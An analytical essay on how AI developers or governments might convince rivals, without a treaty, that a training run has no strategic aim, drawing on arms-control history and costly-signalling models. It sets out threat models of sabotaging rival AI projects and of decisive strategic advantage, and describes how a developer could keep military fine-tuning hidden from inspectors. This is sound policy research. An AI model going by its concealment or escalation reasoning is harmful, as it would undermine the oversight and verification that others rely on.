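# Showing without a treaty that AI work has no strategic aim: unilateral reassurance and its limits

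## What has to be proved, to whom, and why without a treaty?

In international relations, reassurance is an attempt to convince a rival that one does not intend to harm it. Governments and companies that train large AI models may need to offer it, because a model built to help office workers can also help an army plan its supply lines. Suppose a company announces a training run several times larger than any before it and says the result will be a better assistant for paying customers. A rival government can see the data centre in satellite images but cannot tell from them what it is for. The announcement does not settle the question either, since a company with a secret military sponsor would have made the same one. Unilateral reassurance is whatever the company or its government can do on its own to convince the rival, without a treaty or a matching step from the other side.

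### One model, many uses

A training run uses data and computing power ("compute") to produce a model, which starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Software feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts the numbers slightly. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this cycle for weeks or months, and engineers count the compute used in operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. More data and compute have steadily improved performance for at least a decade, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). A company therefore has ordinary commercial reasons to do the largest training run it can afford. An observer who knows the size of a run has some idea of how capable the model may become, but knows very little about who will use it.

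A developer can use the same model to read contracts and intercepted messages. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* describes military variants of two commercial products, available to the US defence department's 3 million staff. The ChatGPT variant does much the same routine document work as the consumer version, and Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon had cleared it for unclassified tasks only.

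Other agreements go further. The journalist Sam Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through a lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed contracts in July 2025, worth up to $200 million each, to build prototypes for uses that ranged from logistics to military intelligence and "warfighting". Because of these contracts, a rival can learn little about a model's eventual users from its commercial origin, a condition that arms control scholars call indistinguishability. The contracts are not evidence that any of the four companies began a training run for a military purpose.

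### The fear of preventive attack

A rival might consider sabotage to prevent another state from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on other states and keep doing so. It would hardly take that step over better military paperwork. AI systems already help to build their successors, so a small lead might grow quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that rivals therefore have an incentive to stop such a feedback loop before it starts.

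In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) base their study of American options on this fear. They define "trampling" as a state's use of an AI advantage to undermine another country's survival, and argue that a government that expected to be trampled might risk nuclear war to prevent it. By "restraint" they mean choosing not to trample when one could, rather than building less. They doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, but think the perception of one could still be dangerous.

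In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang turned the fear into a forecast, which they named "mutual assured AI malfunction". As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, summarise it, states would derail each other's superintelligence projects through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or physical strikes, and the threat of this would keep everyone from racing. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the forecast apart and puts a probability on each step:

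- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

The product is roughly 25%. But for a sender that wants to avoid being attacked, the first two steps matter more, and their product is 42%. These figures are one researcher's judgements, without supporting data, about a scenario in which the United States is heading for superintelligence alone. The actions he considers range from cyberattacks on training runs and hired saboteurs, through missile strikes on data centres, to nuclear detonations that would burn out electronics across the country. He thinks each level of escalation is much less likely than the one before it.

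Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either power going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they think a state might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see a rival's AI improving itself at runaway speed. The case for reassurance holds either way, because hacking and deniable sabotage require far less conviction than a missile strike and could still escalate.

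Patell and Guest argue that reassurance is in the United States' own interest, since a war with a near-equal would do it great harm even if it won. They also point out that the sender rarely has to prove everything. A rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the sender is close to one, and whether the sender would abuse it, and it may expect to catch up later. The sender then only has to keep the rival's fear below the level at which an attack seems worthwhile.

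### Three different claims

The company in the hypothetical could show the rival government signed contracts with banks and hospitals, revenue forecasts, and a budget that makes sense only if the model goes on sale. These records support a *purpose claim*, that this training run serves commercial ends. Even if the rival believes that claim, the records have no bearing on a *completeness claim*, that there is no other project the rival has not been shown. A state with a secret programme would also be willing to show visitors a harmless data centre.

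Patell and Guest make a similar distinction about verification. A rival would have to be confident about the AI systems it knows of, and separately confident that there are no highly capable systems it does not know of. They suggest that the second might require invasive measures, such as tracking large amounts of compute across the United States to rule out secret data centres. A full register of chips would go a long way towards establishing completeness, but it would not establish purpose, because a registered chip can serve any customer.

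Both claims concern the present. The rival also cares about a *non-use claim*: "We will not turn the resulting system against you later." Even perfect knowledge of today's project cannot establish this, because officials leave office, and those who stay may change their minds once overwhelming power comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before gaining a decisive advantage that would bind it afterwards, when international pressure had lost its force. He mentions one candidate, a rule built into AI models against helping to overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would accept such a constraint.

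Evidence about future use also has gaps. Even if the company trained its model to refuse all weapons work, and the refusals held, the rival would still know nothing about a second model in another building.

An honest claim about purpose may still leave the main fear intact. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes two assurances states might want: that AI development will not shift the balance of power, and that it will not threaten other states' sovereignty even if the balance does shift. A run truthfully described as purely commercial could still break the first assurance by making its home country much richer and more inventive.

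### Sender and receiver

The sender is the party that gives the reassurance, and the receiver is the rival government that must judge it. In the hypothetical, the sender is a company, but the receiver fears the state behind it. A government can also be the sender, on behalf of its own laboratories or the industry on its soil. The awkward case is a sincere company whose government later buys, copies or takes over the model.

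Patell and Guest address most of their proposals to the US government, although private companies build the models. They argue that this mismatch is smaller than it looks, because the government can buy strategic capabilities from independent firms and may draw closer to those firms in future. Rivals may also assume close ties where none exist. Their example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go at a superhuman level. They cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

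In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the US government designated the company a supply chain risk. TechRadar reports that the designation is no longer in force, but Google and OpenAI now allow the Pentagon to use their models for "any lawful government purpose". A foreign analyst could take the episode as proof that a firm can refuse its own government, or could conclude that the government punishes firms that refuse and that their competitors have noticed. On either reading, a company's non-use claim is only as reliable as its government's willingness to respect it.

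The receiver is no simpler. Delaney models China and the United States as unified actors and admits that the assumption fits China better. He also observes that many influential people in China seem to doubt that today's kind of model will ever scale to superintelligence. An elaborate reassurance might alarm a receiver that is not yet worried. Patell and Guest see this danger in one of their own proposals, new oversight rules for secret AI-derived weapons, because announcing the rules could lead others to think such weapons were coming. Washington may also be the receiver, asking about a data centre in China.

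### Why act without a treaty?

A treaty needs the consent of both sides, and in late 2026 that consent is missing. President Trump said at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). President Xi had called in July for international cooperation.

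The two governments do have a looser kind of diplomacy. In September they agreed to begin talks by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the agenda was to compare methods for testing models before release and to open a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is one official's account of an understanding between leaders, and none of the items he listed concerns the purpose of a particular training run.

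Treaties are also slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate, opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, while a training run takes months. And AI is hard to verify. Rendall and colleagues write that it "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that existing measurements of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong.

Acting alone removes the need for consent and most of the delay, but verification remains a problem because the receiver still has to decide whether to believe what it sees. Even so, governments have long reassured one another in this way. In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, Ngô Di Lân recalls that President Reagan softened his rhetoric after learning that Soviet officials had mistaken Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise, for the prelude to a nuclear strike. He also cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's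 point that a threat to shoot deters only if the other person believes he will be safe when he stops.

### Brundage's case for credible signals

Writing before the US election of November 2024, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that the world lacks good ways to provide such evidence about AI and urgently needs them. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, starts from the incentives of competitors. A company or army that cannot tell whether its rivals are taking precautions will cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind. If it could tell, it could afford to be careful. He calls an AI system or organisation benign when it is no significant danger to third parties, and he wants outsiders to have high confidence in four things:

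- The organisation will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable others to cause one, or guard its technology so badly that thieves could.
- Its statements about how it evaluates and reduces risks are complete and accurate.
- Its statements about the uses of its technology, and about the limits on those uses, are complete and accurate.
- It has no current plan to harm others on purpose, and if that changed, visible signs would appear early enough for others to respond.

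Brundage's standard is broader than the question in the hypothetical because it also covers accidents and theft. On future use, it is less demanding than a non-use claim, since it requires only enough warning if a promise is about to fail, not a promise that holds forever. That is easier to meet, although a rival that feared a very fast AI takeoff might doubt that any warning would come in time. Brundage treats completeness as a problem for whole countries. He argues that unless someone tracks compute well enough to rule out large illicit projects, suspicion will remain even after a particular project is shown to be benign.

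Brundage concedes that the task is hard, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the information that would prove good intent may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. He is hopeful because AI depends on inputs that can be tracked, such as chips, and because rivals have solved similar problems before. Inspectors visit chemical factories without exposing industrial secrets, and the United States and the Soviet Union ran a Joint Verification Experiment to find out whether they could detect underground nuclear tests. He proposes research, high-profile pilots that begin with commercial AI, and rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims. A lone sender could do only some of this, since much of it would need other governments to take part. He adds that no pre-deployment test in the industry had come near his standard, and that armed forces able to signal benign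 intent might prefer to keep their rivals afraid.

A sender acting alone can declare a policy, such as a public promise not to use its models against other states. It can admit foreign observers to its data centres and laboratories. It can publish how it divides its compute among research, products and government work. It can practise self-restraint by forgoing a training run, a capability or a release and bearing the loss. It can also make strategic use harder, whatever its intentions, for instance by building limits into its chips or housing them in a country it does not control.

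## Why can outsiders not tell commercial AI training from strategic work?

Each of these measures works only if the receiver can see some difference between a commercial project and a strategic one. The size of that difference depends on the technology. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a fermenter that produces vaccines can also produce biological weapons. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), used this variation to explain why states manage to limit some weapons by treaty and fail with others. They argue that a state signing a treaty wants to know enough about its rival to catch cheating, without revealing so much about itself that the rival could use the knowledge in a war.

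### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian ends. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- Physical properties: warships differ from merchant ships in size, shape and material, but some lethal biological agents are microscopic and have peaceful uses too.
- Development pathway: some technologies need the same equipment and techniques for both purposes, while for others the two paths diverge and switching between them is expensive.
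- Doctrine and deployment: in the 1970s, civilian space rockets stood above ground at launch centres, while military missiles sat in underground silos at isolated ranges.
- Speed of conversion: the longer it takes to turn a civilian asset into a weapon, the more time other states have to notice.

The paper weighs the four attributes to give each technology a high or low score. A low score means there is a detection problem, in which a rival needs much more information to be sure that a civilian activity is what it seems, and has to get it from better spying or on-site inspectors.

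Integration is how widely both the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology is cheap and has many applications. High integration worsens the disclosure problem, which is that inspectors can learn more than they came to check. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones might notice a weakness that other military drones share, learn how many drones the country could build in wartime and which factories to bomb first, or take home the design of a valuable commercial battery. The problem is milder for a technology with few uses, since a tour of a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks.

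### The dead zone

The two scores give four combinations, and Vaynman and Volpe expect a different obstacle to arms control in each.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Obstacle to a treaty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Little from the technology itself | Long-range missiles after 1970 |
| High | High | Disclosure: states avoid or restrict inspections | Warships, which the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited without inspectors |
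| Low | Low | Detection: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | Nuclear technology |
| Low | High | Both, in what the authors call the "dead zone" | Cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites after 1970 |

In the dead zone, only close access would satisfy a rival, but granting it is too risky for the other side.

To test this, they listed every technology that states have used as a distinct weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. The list has 24 technologies, five of which changed character over time, which makes 29 episodes. They scored each episode on the two attributes, recorded whether states reached an agreement, and searched the negotiating history for signs that detection or disclosure had constrained the options. By their own coding, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, and five are neutral.

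The dead zone contains five episodes. States considered limits on cyber weapons, drones and space weapons but agreed on none. For motor vehicles, the paper records only that no agreement exists. The exception is biotechnology since 1953, which is covered by the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty has no system for verifying compliance.

This is little evidence for a strong claim, and the same two people scored the causes and judged the fit. They scored chemical technology and modern biotechnology identically, as hard to distinguish, little used by armies, and widespread in civilian industry, yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemicals in the milder detection group. States did agree a treaty with intrusive inspections for chemicals, so widespread civilian use is evidently not enough to rule out inspection.

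AI is not among the 24 technologies. The authors excluded components and enabling technologies, such as microprocessors. In the conclusion, they forecast that military AI will look like civilian AI and that both armies and companies will use it everywhere. They therefore predict that efforts to control it by treaty will face "insurmountable challenges".

### Satellites, missiles and reactors

In the 1960s, American intelligence agencies had little trouble telling a scientific satellite from an orbital weapon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans strategic weapons in orbit, has no verification provisions because US officials thought their own intelligence would be enough. Engineers later built spacecraft that could approach other spacecraft and dock with them. A vehicle that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Over the same period, armies and shipping companies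 came to rely on satellites, so military and civilian uses became more integrated.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add the Space Shuttle to the list of banned systems. The Americans considered it a civilian vehicle and refused. They insisted that they would not use it against satellites "in any respect", but struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to verify this. Although the Shuttle was a single, famous vehicle and the Americans may well have been sincere, they could not prove how they intended to use it.

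The disclosure problem appeared in the later rounds. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because systems built for other missions could also be used against satellites. It added that inspections could create an "unacceptable risk" by exposing military and civilian secrets. By the end of the decade, US officials were stressing that space arms control needed inspectors and observer teams, but they refused to accept the exposure that came with them. In the same years the US and Soviet governments were working out detailed inspections for missiles.

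Vaynman and Volpe dispute some historians' claim that the collapse of détente caused the failure. They reply that the talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the same two governments had signed the SALT II missile agreement that June. SALT II is good evidence against the détente explanation, because the political relationship was the same in both negotiations but the technology was different.

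Officials who dislike a treaty can always say that it is unverifiable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Opponents of a ban could use real technical uncertainty to keep raising the standard for verification.

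Military and space rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart. A 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers failed largely because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the military. The Americans wanted to inspect both military and space sites, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the military had moved its missiles into hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. American analysts could now distinguish them, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this was because the rockets themselves had become more different, and that better satellite cameras played little part.

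Peaceful nuclear work never became easy to tell from weapons work. The plant that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it for a bomb, and a 1963 US intelligence estimate called the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme "scarcely distinguishable" from a peaceful one. But nuclear facilities are separate from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces, so governments could let inspectors in without exposing much else. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. They also recognised that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would reduce its incentive to attack. This gave them a reason to want inspectors apart from their treaty duties.

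### Following a training run from chips to customers

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), which Hickey wrote while working at OpenAI, extends this framework to foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The dilemma, as Hickey describes it, is that the same models will raise both civilian productivity and military strength, so every state will want them and every rival will wonder what they are for. He looks for differences between civilian and military work in a model's inputs, its capabilities, the systems people build around it, and its deployment.

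Suppose the company with the office assistant starts its large training run, and a foreign intelligence service tries to work out the purpose. The service would probably begin with the chips, because it can find them. Daley points out that a training cluster is an industrial installation that needs power, cooling and networking on a large scale. Hickey thinks heat, water and electricity use might even reveal whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. These signs do not identify the purpose, since the same cluster can support commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Chips inside weapons do tend to be different, because durability and reliability matter more there than speed. But an army could buy ordinary commercial chips to sift satellite images or do weapons research in a data centre. Hickey rates the distinguishability of compute as low to medium,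 the highest of the three inputs.

Training data does not reliably show whether a model has a strategic aim. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns general patterns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. A military sponsor would want much the same collection. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller, specialised set of examples to improve the model at particular tasks. If that set consisted of satellite images of missile launchers, an inspector would learn a great deal. But fine-tuning takes little computing power, so a developer with a strategic aim could keep military examples out of the commercial run and add them later in another building.

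Outsiders can infer little about the purpose of a company's AI work from its staff. Heavy hiring together with large chip purchases suggests that the company is building a foundation model, but the same engineers could build one for office work or for an army. Job advertisements that ask for security clearances would reveal more, although a company with a routine government contract would also need cleared staff.

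Training code is the least informative input for telling commercial from strategic work, and Hickey rates its distinguishability as very low. Its broad principles are public, but its details are closely guarded. Even with full access, an outsider would probably learn little, because the code works the same way whether the training examples are contracts or intercepted messages. Most of what matters in a foundation model is in its weights, which researchers can interpret only in part, rather than in the source code, where Vaynman and Volpe expected any sign of military use to be buried.

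A finished model can at least be tested, but its most valuable abilities have both civilian and military uses. Long-term planning helps a logistics firm and a general staff, and Hickey expects the boundary to fade further as models become more general. The trained model also fits into a fairly small file, which a government could quickly copy and fine-tune. AI therefore does very badly on speed of conversion, the fourth of Vaynman and Volpe's attributes.

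The difference becomes easy to see from outside only when someone builds the model into a working system. Hickey rates the visibility of this difference as medium for software and high for hardware, because weapons are specialised objects that armies test and station in observable ways. His example is Aegis, an American missile defence system. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported a plan to deploy it because it could stop medium-range missiles from Iran but would do little against Russia's own. This narrow capability made the American assurance believable. A general model alone provides no such reassurance, although a missile it guides still has a limited range.

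An inspector with access to the fine-tuning data might notice a strategic purpose fairly early, while an outside observer might have to wait until the model is running inside a military system. That is late for an observer who fears the training run itself. The observer may also miss the most dangerous uses, such as weapons research or automated AI development, because these need no distinctive hardware.

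Hickey offers a rough measure of how far civilian AI progress spills over into military capability. If an *x* per cent improvement in commercial models raises military capability by *y* per cent, the ratio is *y/x*. The closer it is to 1, the less a civilian purpose should reassure anyone. If a 10 per cent commercial gain brings a 9 per cent military gain, the ratio is 0.9, and a rival has almost as much to fear from commercial development as from a weapons project. In July 2024 Hickey thought the ratio was low, because models were too unreliable for many military settings and armies would need to test them and retrain staff. The Pentagon signed contracts with leading developers a year later, which makes it harder to assume that the ratio is still low, although the contracts do not measure it.

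### Hickey's proposals for making the difference visible

Hickey takes his model from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty was possible because each side could recognise the other's missiles. He suggests four steps for AI. States could agree on red lines, for instance against models that copy themselves. They could share information, perhaps through a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies" under which they would test each other's models. They could use AI to search satellite images and sensor data for signs of cheating. And they could limit the weapons that carry AI instead of the models, because only the weapons are visible.

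Most of this needs a partner, but a sender acting alone could still publish its test results, enforce terms of use against military customers, and keep its commercial models separate from any it builds for an army. Hickey notes that sharing tests of a public model puts few secrets at risk, because anyone can run them. For the same reason, the receiver would learn little it could not find out for itself. Separate, specialised models would be more informative, since a narrow commercial model is less useful to an army. But as he admits, the industry is moving towards more general models, and a company that chose the narrow kind would give up much of what its customers pay for.

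Hickey's third proposal could make cheating harder or easier to hide. AI can combine images, radio signals and shipping records faster than human analysts can, and a cheat would have to falsify all of them consistently. But AI also makes convincing fakes easier to produce. Hickey leaves open which effect will be larger.

### Does the pessimism apply to a sender who wants to be seen?

Vaynman and Volpe set out to explain failed treaties, and their prediction about AI only partly applies to a sender acting alone. The detection problem still applies, because commercial and strategic work look alike even when the sender means well. Even if the company let the rival's engineers walk through its data centre every day, they would see the same chips doing the same arithmetic that a strategic project would need.

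The disclosure problem changes more. Under a treaty, inspectors have rights, and the inspected state must worry about everything they might ask for. A lone sender decides what to show and can stop when the risk becomes too great. It can also choose a site with few other secrets, such as a data centre that does no government work, which recreates on a small scale the isolation that made nuclear inspections tolerable. But the receiver knows that the sender chose what to show, so finding no strategic work there proves little.

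Reassurance also requires a lower standard of proof than treaty verification. A treaty partner wants to catch every violation that matters militarily, but evidence too weak to verify a treaty might still reassure a receiver enough to prevent an attack.

Daley describes a difficulty that would affect both cases, using the example of an agreement under which the United States and China declare all training runs above a certain size. An analyst who combined even a narrow series of reports about chip use with power consumption and hiring records could learn how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing base is. Better AI would let the analyst extract more from the same reports. Fearing this, the reporting side discloses less, which leaves the other side with more doubt and leads it to ask for more access. Daley's partial remedy is "filterability", a monitoring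 channel that separates the one fact the receiver needs from everything else and lets the inspected party check what went through. He regards it as unproven against a determined state. Filterability would also help only with disclosure, because even a perfect filter that passed on the size of a training run could not pass on a difference in purpose that the data do not contain.

The nuclear industry's experiments with 3D printing offer a more hopeful argument, because digital production leaves records, even though printing also seems to make secret weapons work easier. A printer can switch between parts without new moulds or tools that might alert a visitor, and its instructions are files that anyone can email. But manufacturers already fit some metal printers with remote sensors for business reasons. If suppliers linked these data along the whole supply chain, an honest energy programme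 could show a continuous pattern of peaceful production. A weapons programme would struggle to imitate that pattern, and staying out of the system would look suspicious.

AI training is digital throughout, so it produces many records of which jobs ran, on which chips, for how long and on what data. This gives a developer an advantage over a nuclear supplier, but the records are weaker evidence of purpose. An inspector who found a file for 3D printing a plutonium sphere would have good reason for alarm, even if the company called it an experiment. A record of a pre-training run describes a vast amount of arithmetic that could be useful to anybody. The nearest equivalent to the plutonium file is a fine-tuning set full of military material, and a developer with something to hide would leave it out. Tamper-resistant chips might one day prevent false entries, but they could not reveal a purpose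 that the entries do not show. The argument about 3D printing was itself a hypothesis about a young technology, with no cases to support it.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capability, and watch for the effects of prohibited actions. It is hard to tell whether a manoeuvring satellite is a weapon, but many countries can see the debris when a missile destroys a satellite. The United States was therefore able to give up destructive anti-satellite missile tests in 2022 without opening its satellites to inspection. An equivalent for AI might be a commitment not to use models to attack another country's power grid.

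The paper acknowledges that a rule about behaviour lets other states respond only after the damage is done, but suggests this may be tolerable when no treaty on the technology itself is verifiable. It often would be for a cyberattack or a satellite test, because the victim survives and can retaliate. It is much less tolerable if the fear is that a rival will use a decisive strategic advantage, since the first violation might leave the victim unable to respond. A rule about behaviour also does not establish why a system was trained, so the company could keep its promise for years while the rival still wondered what the training run had been for.

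## When does a signal separate a benign sender from a pretender?

A rival that cannot see the purpose of a training run can still see what the sender is willing to give up. A benign sender, one without a strategic aim, may accept a burden that a strategic sender would refuse. Political scientists call such a burden a costly signal. They took the idea from economics, where Michael Spence developed it in the 1970s using the example of education. In his model, a degree teaches nothing an employer needs, but able students find it easier to earn. If the degree is hard enough, only able students get one, so employers can treat it as evidence of ability.

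### Cheap talk and the condition for separation

Game theorists would call the office-assistant company's announcement cheap talk, because it is easy to make whether it is true or false. A benign company and a pretender would both make it to keep their data centres safe, so the rival learns nothing from it.

A measure that requires a sacrifice from the sender can separate the benign type from the strategic type under two conditions. The benign type must lose less by adopting the measure than it gains from the rival's trust, and the strategic type must lose more than it gains from that trust. Only the benign type then adopts the measure. If both types adopt it, they pool, and the rival learns nothing about which type it faces.

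In a hypothetical example, the rival's trust is worth 10 units to either type of developer, mostly because it averts sabotage or attack. A developer can offer to commit its whole cluster to paying customers for a year, in a way the rival can check. A commercial developer would lose 6 units by doing this, mainly in flexibility, and come out 4 ahead. A developer with a military sponsor would lose 14, because its secret work would be set back a year, and end up 4 behind. Only the commercial developer makes the offer, so the rival can believe it.

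Now suppose the customers use the same model the sponsor wants. A year of commercial service then delays nothing, so the strategic type gives up 6 by making the offer, just as the benign type does. Both types gain 4 on net, so both make the offer, and it doesn't separate them.

The measure can also fail when the costs do differ. Suppose it again costs the honest company 6 and the strategic type 14, but the strategic type values the rival's trust at 20, because being left alone brings it safety now and dominance later. The strategic type then gains 6 by pretending, more than the honest company gains by telling the truth.

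AI makes both failures likely. Because benign and strategic AI work are hard to tell apart, a measure tends to cost both types of sender similar amounts, and the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage makes trust worth more to the pretender. A measure can also cost too much for even an honest sender to adopt. If it cost an honest company 12 and a dishonest one 14, and trust were worth 10 to each, neither would adopt it, and observers could not tell them apart.

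### Quek's four mechanisms

How a signal works depends on the kind of cost its sender bears. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costs by whether the sender incurs them when sending the signal or later, and by whether they depend on what the sender does afterwards. The political scientist James Fearon had already described two of the four combinations, sunk costs and tying hands. Quek added installment costs and reducible costs.

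If the company pays foreign engineers to audit its training run, the fee is a *sunk cost*, because the company can't recover it whatever happens next. If it promises to pay for a permanent monitoring office, the yearly bills are *installment costs*. A public promise never to arm a military, backed by a heavy penalty, *ties its hands*, because the company pays only if it breaks the promise. A deposit that the company gets back by keeping its promise is a *reducible cost*.

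Most real signals mix these types of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an ally's territory, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep an installment cost. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation was immediately expensive and disruptive, but it would have reduced American losses in a war, so it was partly a reducible cost. Unlike sunk costs, installment costs have the weakness that the sender may stop paying them. A company that can close its monitoring office next year has to give the rival another reason to expect the office to stay open.

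Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The description gave the threat a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and said when X would incur it. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

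| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays if it breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: the sender recovers the cost by keeping its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

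An expensive signal made the threat more believable than a free one under three of the four mechanisms. Under the fourth, installment costs, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.147). A low-cost signal of 2 did better than a free one only when the sender could recover the cost by following through. Its failure to help under the other three mechanisms fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals weak resolve. Quek tentatively suggests that the exception arises because people find it natural for a sender to follow through when doing so gets its money back.

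Comparisons along the table's rows are more reliable than comparisons down its columns. At zero cost, the four descriptions amount to the same free threat, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. Wording alone therefore moved opinion by more than a point, while a high-cost tied-hands signal moved it by less than half a point. Behaviour may also differ from opinion. In Quek's earlier experimental games, receivers were no more likely to give way after a sunk-cost signal than without one. The 2017 results are also limited to threats of war, since no participant judged a promise of peace.

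### Patell and Guest's model

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model of threats to promises of restraint, and ask which of the four mechanisms could reassure a rival that fears a decisive strategic advantage. Their sender is either restrained or aggressive, which corresponds to the benign and strategic types here. The game has three stages:

1. The sender, who knows its own type, chooses a signal of size *m*.
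2. The receiver sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game.
3. If there was no attack, the sender obtains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

An attack costs each side *c*. Exploitation harms the receiver by *h*, which is larger than *c*, and brings a strategic sender a gain of *g*. A benign sender gains nothing from it. When the sender ties its hands, the payoffs are:

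| Outcome | Benign sender | Strategic sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver attacks | −*c* | −*c* | −*c* |
| The sender exploits its advantage | −*m* | *g* − *m* | −*h* |
| The sender holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other mechanisms differ only in the rows where the sender pays *m*. It pays a sunk cost in all three rows, an installment cost in the two rows without an attack, and a reducible cost in the first two rows, since it recovers the money if it holds back.

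Sunk costs fail because a strategic sender will pay more than a benign one to avoid an attack. Suppose the receiver attacks anyone who does not pay, either sender would lose *c* = 10 in an attack, and a strategic sender also hopes to gain *g* = 50 later. The benign sender will pay up to 10 to avoid the attack, while the strategic sender will pay up to 60, because an attack would also deprive it of the later gain. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the strategic sender would therefore deter the benign one too. Installment costs fail in the same way, since the sender owes them whether or not it later exploits its advantage. Patell and Guest see one indirect use for sunk costs, since voters may resent a government that spends heavily on a promise and then breaks it.

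Tying hands does not separate the types either. A strategic sender can always make the same promise, escape the attack, and decide later. At worst it holds back and gets 0, which is better than the −10 from being attacked. But the promise can change its decision. With a penalty of 20, a strategic sender breaks its word and keeps 30. With a penalty of 60, it would lose 10 by breaking its word, so it holds back. In general, it holds back if the penalty, *m*, is at least as large as the gain from breaking its word, *g*. Reducible costs have the same threshold.

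So in this model a successful promise of restraint is a pooling result. The receiver never learns which type it faces, and doesn't need to, because neither type will exploit the advantage. A large enough penalty could therefore support a sender's non-use claim while leaving its purpose claim as doubtful as before.

Patell and Guest find one exception in which tying hands or reducible costs separate the types. They suppose that a strategic sender fears losing its lead, so holding back lowers its payoff by *r*. It will then decline to send the signal if *r* is at least *c* and the penalty is at least *g* + *c*. With the numbers above, these thresholds are 10 and 60. The pretender gives itself away only because it would rather be attacked now than leave its advantage unused, and few rivals would want to rely on it having that preference.

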